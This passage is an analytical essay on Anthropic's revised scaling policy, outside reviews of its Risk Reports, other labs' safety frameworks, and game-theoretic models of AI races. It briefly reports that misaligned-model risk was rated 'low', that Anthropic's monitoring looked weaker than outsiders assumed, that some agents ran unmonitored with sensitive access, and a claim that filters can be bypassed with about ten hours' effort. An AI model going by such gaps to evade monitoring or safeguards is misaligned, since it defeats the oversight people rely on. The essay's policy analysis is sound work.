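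Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies dropping the promise with almost the same argument as the general objection to AI governance. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the promise before any rival had forced the choice. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

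Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments but will publicly grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

The reports have a rule for marginal risk, meaning the danger that one company's models add to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose one unguarded model gives terrorists a 5% chance of building a weapon, and a second, similar model raises the chance to 5.5%. The second company can truthfully say that it added only half a percentage point, even though the chance would be zero if neither company had released its model. If each company expects the other to release first, both can make this argument. Anthropic still allows itself to make it when the industry's overall risk is high, but it must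 then compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. It must also get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

### Three promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic did retain some promises to delay in an appendix on competitors, but they apply only if rivals are in a particular position. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

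The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a developer use its lead to take extra precautions, and both are limited because leads are short.

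In the scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures", every rival that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic promises that in this case it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it does. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of these rivals, so it would not apply if even one were careless, and might not if one were secretive.

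"General upleveling" covers less dramatic cases. If a competitor has adopted a safeguard that is clearly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not to delay anything in the meantime.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model, and that one rival has strong safeguards while the other has hardly any. Anthropic has no lead that would require it to wait, and because one rival is careless, it does not have to match the careful one. Only the upleveling promise still applies, and it never requires a delay. The appendix therefore does not require Anthropic to slow down in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that the objection to AI governance describes. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the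 appendix does not cover.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. If companies knew exactly what their rivals were doing, the two rules might lead to the same behaviour. But companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and when evidence is missing, the new rule favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured caution.

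### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, the non-profit evaluator, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, which he defended at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not the company.

His most basic reason is that he sees no benefit when only the responsible companies slow down. He says he never intended these policies to have that result, and METR already suggested a way out for companies whose rivals rushed ahead when it first described the policies in 2023. He thinks that pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also suggests that a company in the lead can propose a truce more credibly than one that has fallen behind. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right under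 some future conditions, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

The old policy also assumed that a model would cross a recognisable line from safe to dangerous. Karnofsky instead describes a long grey zone in which a company can't show that the risk is low or convince others that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help people build biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they would help. A company that stopped in the grey zone would be asking governments to act on a danger it couldn't demonstrate.

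Anthropic was also far from being able to meet its old rules for more advanced models. Karnofsky says people generally understood these rules to require protection from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build that much security in time without pausing, potentially for years.

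If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require a costly pause. Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he expected honest reports to be easier to write once a bad finding no longer forced a pause.

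This is the most informative part of his case, because an insider is admitting how the incentives worked. But his admission equally supports another remedy, since Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let someone else decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Removing the consequence makes it easier to answer that question honestly, but it also makes the answer matter less.

Karnofsky cites the ASL-3 filters as evidence that the old policy did some good. Building them took cooperation from many parts of the company that had other priorities, and he believes this would not have happened without a public deadline. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than a world record. Habryka, replying to his post, thought the filters were a weak example. He estimated that about ten hours of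 effort would get around the safeguards on basically any model, which would only slightly delay someone seriously trying to build a weapon, though he said he had not studied the question for long.

### Do the rivals want restraint at all?

Anthropic and Karnofsky describe the underlying problem differently. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", which implies that all the developers would gain from joint restraint. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit today's situation. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, though he declines to name them.

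The two descriptions call for different remedies. If all developers prefer a joint slowdown to a race, they mainly need assurance about one another, and conditional promises could provide some of it. But if even one capable developer would rather race, promises won't persuade it to join, and somebody has to compel it. Stopping alone is risky for Anthropic under either description, but Karnofsky's description gives the company much less reason to work on the appendix about competitors. He says he expects the appendix to do little good or harm. He sees it as a signal of intentions, since Anthropic can rarely know what safeguards its rivals have or what they are training.

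He wrote in February 2026, before the employees' open letter on pacing and the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for international coordination. The letter and those calls are evidence that the leading companies, at least, have more interest in joint restraint than he assumed. They are weaker evidence about the companies behind the leaders, which were the ones he was worried about.

### What the critics say Anthropic lost

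Few of the best-informed critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise. Habryka called the earlier policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz preferred an open change to a quiet breach later.

They complain that others had relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they were ready to pause if they couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. He had told them that such security was unachievable and that Anthropic would end up changing the standard, but they dismissed this. The company gained a lot from people's belief in the promise, which made working there easier to justify. Mowshowitz sees this as a repeat of an earlier episode. Many people had understood that Anthropic would not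 advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did so and said it had never promised not to.

Karnofsky accepts significant responsibility for the change and agrees that Anthropic gave too strong an impression of a binding promise. He points out that the text always allowed revisions and an exception, and he objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to see it that way. Other companies may think the same, and if they do, holding them strictly to voluntary promises will lead them to make fewer. But rivals and governments can't plan much around a promise that a company can drop whenever it becomes hard to keep, and an agreement between competitors would need something firmer.

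Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Another concern is that Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must get an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic says this is because no established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to hire such organisations would help to create them.

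Their verdict is mixed. They reacted badly at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have put it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, as it did. They think this third option was the best available, but that its net effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do.

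That conclusion depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. They acknowledge that a real pause would have been a far stronger warning than a published report, so a reader who thinks the old promise had even a modest chance of holding will consider its loss more serious than they do.

Williams and Freund also said that a company that blames collective action should push harder for regulation. Amodei addressed this in October 2026, in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 and his own public call in June for governments to have the power to block model releases. He defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility. Calvin had also objected that Anthropic now has a separate "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy the law. He considers this framework weaker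 than the RSP, and it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If regulators hold Anthropic to that framework, the company could break a promise in the RSP without breaking SB 53.

### The first outside reviews

Anthropic began seeking outside reviews before its policy required any. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

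The second report, which ran to 186 pages, came out in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, highlights two admissions. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain those filters whatever its rivals do, so it fell short of that promise without knowing it. The failure was an ordinary lapse in implementation, not a result of competition.

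The admissions are some evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that the new reports would be more candid. Mowshowitz (2026), who had doubted the reports' value, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong. One section he discusses is about AI agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions, with access to sensitive resources.

METR published two reviews of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.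 Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. So outsiders could publish an unflattering judgement, but only with the company's permission.

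### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The November review covers the threshold for automating AI research, which matters most under the new policy. Anthropic has defined it in five different ways since October 2024. Under the latest definition, from 8 July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the rate of progress and the trend points to still faster acceleration.

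Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, a year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much better access than before, including to staff and to unreleased models' scores. Its accompanying study found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential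 RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the study and the policy together that the threshold "has already been crossed".

The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so Anthropic could reasonably disagree. But Anthropic set the threshold itself, and revised it a week before the date that the Risk Report covers. The July revision was partly meant to clarify that fast progress does not count if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic published that reasoning, and the revision may not have changed the result. Still, the company is interpreting a standard it has just rewritten, and some of the pressure that Karnofsky described remains.

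Under the old policy, a finding like Cotra's would have raised the question of a pause, because Anthropic could not have met the security requirement. Under the new policy, it mostly leads to more reporting. If Anthropic agreed that it had a highly capable model, it would need an outside review of any heavily redacted report, and its promises about competitors would apply, with the gaps already described. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also defended redacting much of METR's evidence, on the grounds that explaining what drives the acceleration could help rivals copy it. That danger is real, but the redactions also make METR's study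 hard for others to check.

### How other companies score

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The low scores on weights reflect how little outsiders can check, and not necessarily poor security, since a company that does good security work in secret would also score zero.

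The companies that signed up at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. Twenty companies eventually signed. By Williams and Freund's count, twelve companies had a framework in March 2026, so at least eight signatories had none more than a year after the deadline. Anthropic signed, and its decision to drop the pause is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop models whose risks it could not keep below its limits.

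A company's safety framework may be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so most could have done much better by adopting what others already did. Hardly any of the companies said at what level of capability they would pause.

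The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause, grades companies on their wider conduct. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or D−. No company scored higher than a D on its plans for preventing catastrophe from AI that exceeds human ability. The institute may grade harshly because of its campaigning, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the top three companies and the rest.

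### Other companies' exceptions for rivals

In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic divided its policy in much the same way, making some of its safeguards depend on other companies.

OpenAI's exception followed in April 2025. OpenAI says that before relaxing a requirement because of a rival's release, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

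Meta's February 2025 framework takes rivals into account less visibly. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely, and Meta can rate it as less dangerous without any formal exception.

The fear that Anthropic's revision would give others cover to weaken their policies came late, because three of the largest developers had already left themselves room to do so. Each company's policy lets it relax its safeguards if the others are careless, so one company's carelessness can release the rest. All of them could end up with weaker safeguards without any of them breaking a promise.

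Companies have nevertheless held models back. OpenAI shelved one in September 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but, according to Amodei, limited them to selected partners until June because of what they could do in cyberattacks. This was the company's most costly delay of the year, yet its main safety policy, the RSP, had stopped mentioning cyber operations when it was revised that same February.

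That fits Karnofsky's view that such policies work mostly through people inside a company who take them seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, came to a similar view from a more critical position. In an essay quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that the companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz adds that anyone determined to game a rule can do so, and that he sees no hope in laws or company commitments without a strong safety culture. If they are right, a published framework is a poor guide to what the company will do under pressure, and a change of leadership or staff could matter more than a change in the text.

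## When does caution by one developer raise the risk for everyone?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared that the least careful developers would take the lead. One developer's caution makes the world less safe in this way only if rivals keep racing and their lead adds more danger than the caution removes. People often argue only for the first condition, as if it were enough.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

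In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that want to be first to build AI able to replace human thinking in most tasks. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared danger.

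Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 1. Each cell gives our country's payoff and then the rival's:

| | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep normal pace | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| We accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates too. So both accelerate and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

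Now raise the shared cost to 3:

| | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep normal pace | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| We accelerate | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Accelerating against a restrained rival now yields 5, which is less than the 6 from joint restraint. Neither country wants to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep, but each still wants to race if the other races. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each chase a rabbit instead if they doubt the other. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that competition between states to build superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma.

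A country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is its extra chance of coming first multiplied by the advantage of being first. Here the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is above 2.

In both tables, the best response to a rival who races is to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a pessimistic argument on this. A catastrophe that would hit everyone appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so even an enormous one may not deter anyone. That is correct for a country that is sure its rival will go ahead just as dangerously. Raising the loss from 1 to 3 lowers both of our payoffs in the right-hand column by the same amount. But the loss doesn't cancel in the left-hand column, where our own choice decides whether the danger arises.

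*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a loss of control must be for the race to switch from one game to the other. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from losing control of the AI, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival has stopped, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and stopping is worth nothing, so stopping is better if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that has stopped can't win.

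The post calls nine to one a conservative ratio, since losing control could mean extinction. But the ratio depends on what the people in charge want. One commenter noted that for an individual leader, fast progress might decide whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only people now alive, puts the threshold for acceptable risk at about 97%. A leader who reasons that way will build at almost any risk, whatever assurances they get about rivals.

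If the risk is low and the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing, both sides may even prefer a joint race to a joint pause. Game theorists call this deadlock, and neither side then has a reason to negotiate a pause.

### What would show which game it is?

We can't tell from calls for a joint slowdown whether AI developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatures. If the labs and the signatories mean what they say, they are not in the game called deadlock, where players prefer a joint race. But their statements don't show whether a company would hold back once it knew that the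 others had.

Better evidence would come from how a company reacts when a rival visibly slows down, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model that September. A company in a stag hunt would see the delay as a reason to wait, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would see it as an opportunity. A single case would not prove much, since rivals may expect the delay to be short.

What companies are willing to reveal also matters. To cooperate in a stag hunt, players mainly need to know what the others are doing, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need penalties. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Such access could make it easier for rivals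 to trust each other, so the offers are some evidence of a stag hunt. Granting access is also a fairly small concession, because it does not limit how fast either company develops its models.

Finally, two companies facing the same danger can be playing different games, because the game depends partly on how large each believes the danger is, whether or not that belief is right. According to the August post, Amodei and Musk have each put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". At nine to one, Amodei and Musk would be at or above the threshold for a stag hunt, and Altman might be below it.

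### A race that rewards cutting corners

The RAND tables offer only two choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose exactly how careful to be. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
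3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.2. The world then faces a 50% chance of disaster instead of 20%.

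Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of the *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But it also adds *ε* of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so every team chooses this safety level, up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower it.

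These are the chances of disaster when *μ* is 1, which means that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible team:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
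| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. Adding teams raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. At *μ* = 5 and enmity *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

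Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest in their model, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. When all teams have full information, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is complete (1) and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. The leading team in this model therefore chooses more safety when its lead is larger, as those who want careful developers to stay ahead would expect.

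A team can still reduce the risk of disaster by being more careful than its rival. In the top-left case of the table, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If one moves to 0.7, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 32%, but the chance of disaster also falls, from 50% to about 44%, because the rival that now usually wins is no more dangerous than before. If the rival can respond, its best reply is to raise its own safety level to about 0.62, since it no longer has to take as much risk to win. The chance of disaster then falls to about 34%.

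### Later models

The 2013 model assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that every lab's work adds to a common danger. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. If they race, each uses 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%, so the lone lab achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

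Anthropic has made a similar point about itself. According to Fudan University, the company's report on a possible pause concluded that one lab stopping alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause. That is a good reason to prefer a joint pause, but it doesn't show that stopping alone would make things worse.

In Gan's model, when one lab holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for leading is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway. The prize must be more than three times as large with three labs, and more than eight times with four. Otherwise the others speed up. The number of labs also affects how hard they race, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues: two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capabilities, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because the 75% starting risk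 comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At a starting risk of 25%, labs still race faster than a common rule would allow, but the rule prevents much less harm than at 75%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two countries, one of which is ahead. Each can race, with a 15% chance that its AI escapes control if it wins, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A country that pauses can still win, but more slowly. Under some conditions both pause or both race, and under others they are in a stag hunt. In another case, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake.

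This is close to what opponents of a lone pause fear. To put numbers into the formulas, suppose the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 82% of the time if both countries did the same thing. At a moderate level of technical uncertainty, the laggard will race against a paused leader unless it thinks losing control is at least 1.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the laggard takes advantage of the pause and races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 68%. But the world is still safer than if both had raced, because only the laggard's AI can escape control, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 5%.

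In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. If the danger is high enough, endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In one intermediate example where the rival never slows down, a leader that waits for it to catch up gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by continuing to race.

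Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies hide their most advanced models, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone notices. In the 2013 model, information about rivals is dangerous because the teams choose once and can't react, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take risks. Companies that can react can also use this information to keep an agreement going.

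### How much of its lead can a careful developer give up?

In the later models, racing developers are equally dangerous, but the objection is about a more reckless rival. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a careful developer has a 0.8 chance of leading, and a careless rival leads otherwise. The chance of an AI disaster is 0.2 if the careful developer leads and 0.4 if the rival does, so the total risk is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. The careful developer then adopts precautions that halve its own risk to 0.1 but make it less likely to lead. If *q* is its new chance of leading, the total risk is 0.1*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 − 0.3*q*, which is below 0.24 as long as *q* is above 0.533. The precautions therefore raise the total risk only if they reduce the developer's chance of leading from 80% to below about 53%.

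The threshold depends on how dangerous the rival is:

| Careless rival's risk | Total risk before the precautions | Chance of leading the careful developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no riskier) | 0.20 | Any |
| 0.25 (slightly riskier) | 0.21 | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 0.90 (far riskier) | 0.34 | 70% |

The careful developer can give up most of its lead if the rival is only slightly riskier, but only about ten percentage points if the rival is far riskier. A complete and permanent halt, which reduces *q* to zero, raises the total risk whenever the rival is riskier than the careful developer was before halting.

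The safety gained matters at least as much. If precautions reduce the developer's risk only from 0.2 to 0.18, and the rival's risk is 0.4, the developer must keep a 73% chance of leading to avoid raising the overall risk. Paperwork that makes a model hardly any safer can therefore backfire even when it causes little delay. The objection's two halves are connected because a badly designed rule is more likely to backfire in this way.

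The rival may also change its behaviour. If it becomes more careful and its risk falls from 0.4 to 0.35, the threshold drops from 53% to 44%. If it sees a chance to win and takes more risks, raising its risk to 0.5, the threshold rises to 65%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. If companies behave similarly, this gives some reason to expect a rival that catches up to become more careful. But the careful developer may become less careful once it falls behind, and unsafe choices in the experiment endangered only the player who made them.

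When a careful developer has several rivals, how much its caution raises the total risk depends on which of them gain the ground it loses. If most of it goes to a company that is nearly as careful, the total risk hardly rises, even if a much less careful developer is in fifth place.

All of this assumes that only the leader's AI can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that both developers finish their systems and either system can independently cause a disaster. The total risk is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 before the precautions and 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 after them, whoever finishes first. Losing the lead therefore doesn't reduce safety unless the precautions make the rival more reckless. The argument for staying ahead holds only if the leader can protect the world from everyone behind it.

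### The winner may also lose

Katja Grace questioned the comparison between AI development and an arms race in Time in 2023. One side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case even the developer that finishes first loses by rushing. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint despite the risk of breaking the ice, reasoning that Bob might sprint anyway and "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

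The sprinter's reasoning is poor if Bob would have walked, because the sprint creates the danger it was meant to prevent. The reasoning is still poor if Bob is already sprinting, because a second runner puts more strain on the ice and does nothing to stop Bob. It makes sense only if reaching the shore first would let the sprinter hold Bob back or save the others. The analogy leaves out this possibility, but supporters of staying ahead believe it applies to AI.

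Grace argues that whether slowing down is best depends on how much safer it makes things, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much each extra racer adds to the danger, and how others respond. She also points out that the people making the decision have their own stakes. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most of the public, but it matters a great deal to the companies' investors and researchers. A company may therefore lose a lot by being careful while the rest of the world loses very little, and its staff are badly placed to tell the company's loss from the world's.

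### What "stay ahead, then make it safe" requires

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He said Anthropic had looked for a middle way and that he now thought more prudence was necessary. The middle way is to stay at the frontier and deal with the hardest safety problems from there. For this to be the best plan, a developer has to believe most of the following:

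- Its AI will be clearly safer than its rivals' when the danger is greatest.
- It will have a long enough lead to stop and use the time for safety, and will actually stop.
- Researchers can solve the remaining safety problems in that time.
- Its safe AI will prevent others from causing a disaster later.
- Its rivals would not slow down if it did.
- Its own progress does not make rivals go faster, by teaching them what works or frightening them into spending more.

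The plan can be reasonable even if some of these assumptions are doubtful, but several are hard to believe together. If safety is easy enough to achieve during a short lead, a careless rival will probably achieve a fair amount of it too, and then it matters less who wins. If safety is very hard, a short lead won't give anyone enough time to achieve it. The plan works best when safety is moderately hard, so that a careful developer can achieve it in the time available and a careless one can't or won't. Rivals also have to be close enough to overtake a developer that pauses today, yet far enough behind that it can pause later.

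According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is much longer than any single developer's current lead, so the time would have to come from a joint slowdown. He also said that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. On that view, staying at the frontier was a good plan at first but became a worse one as models improved.

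### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

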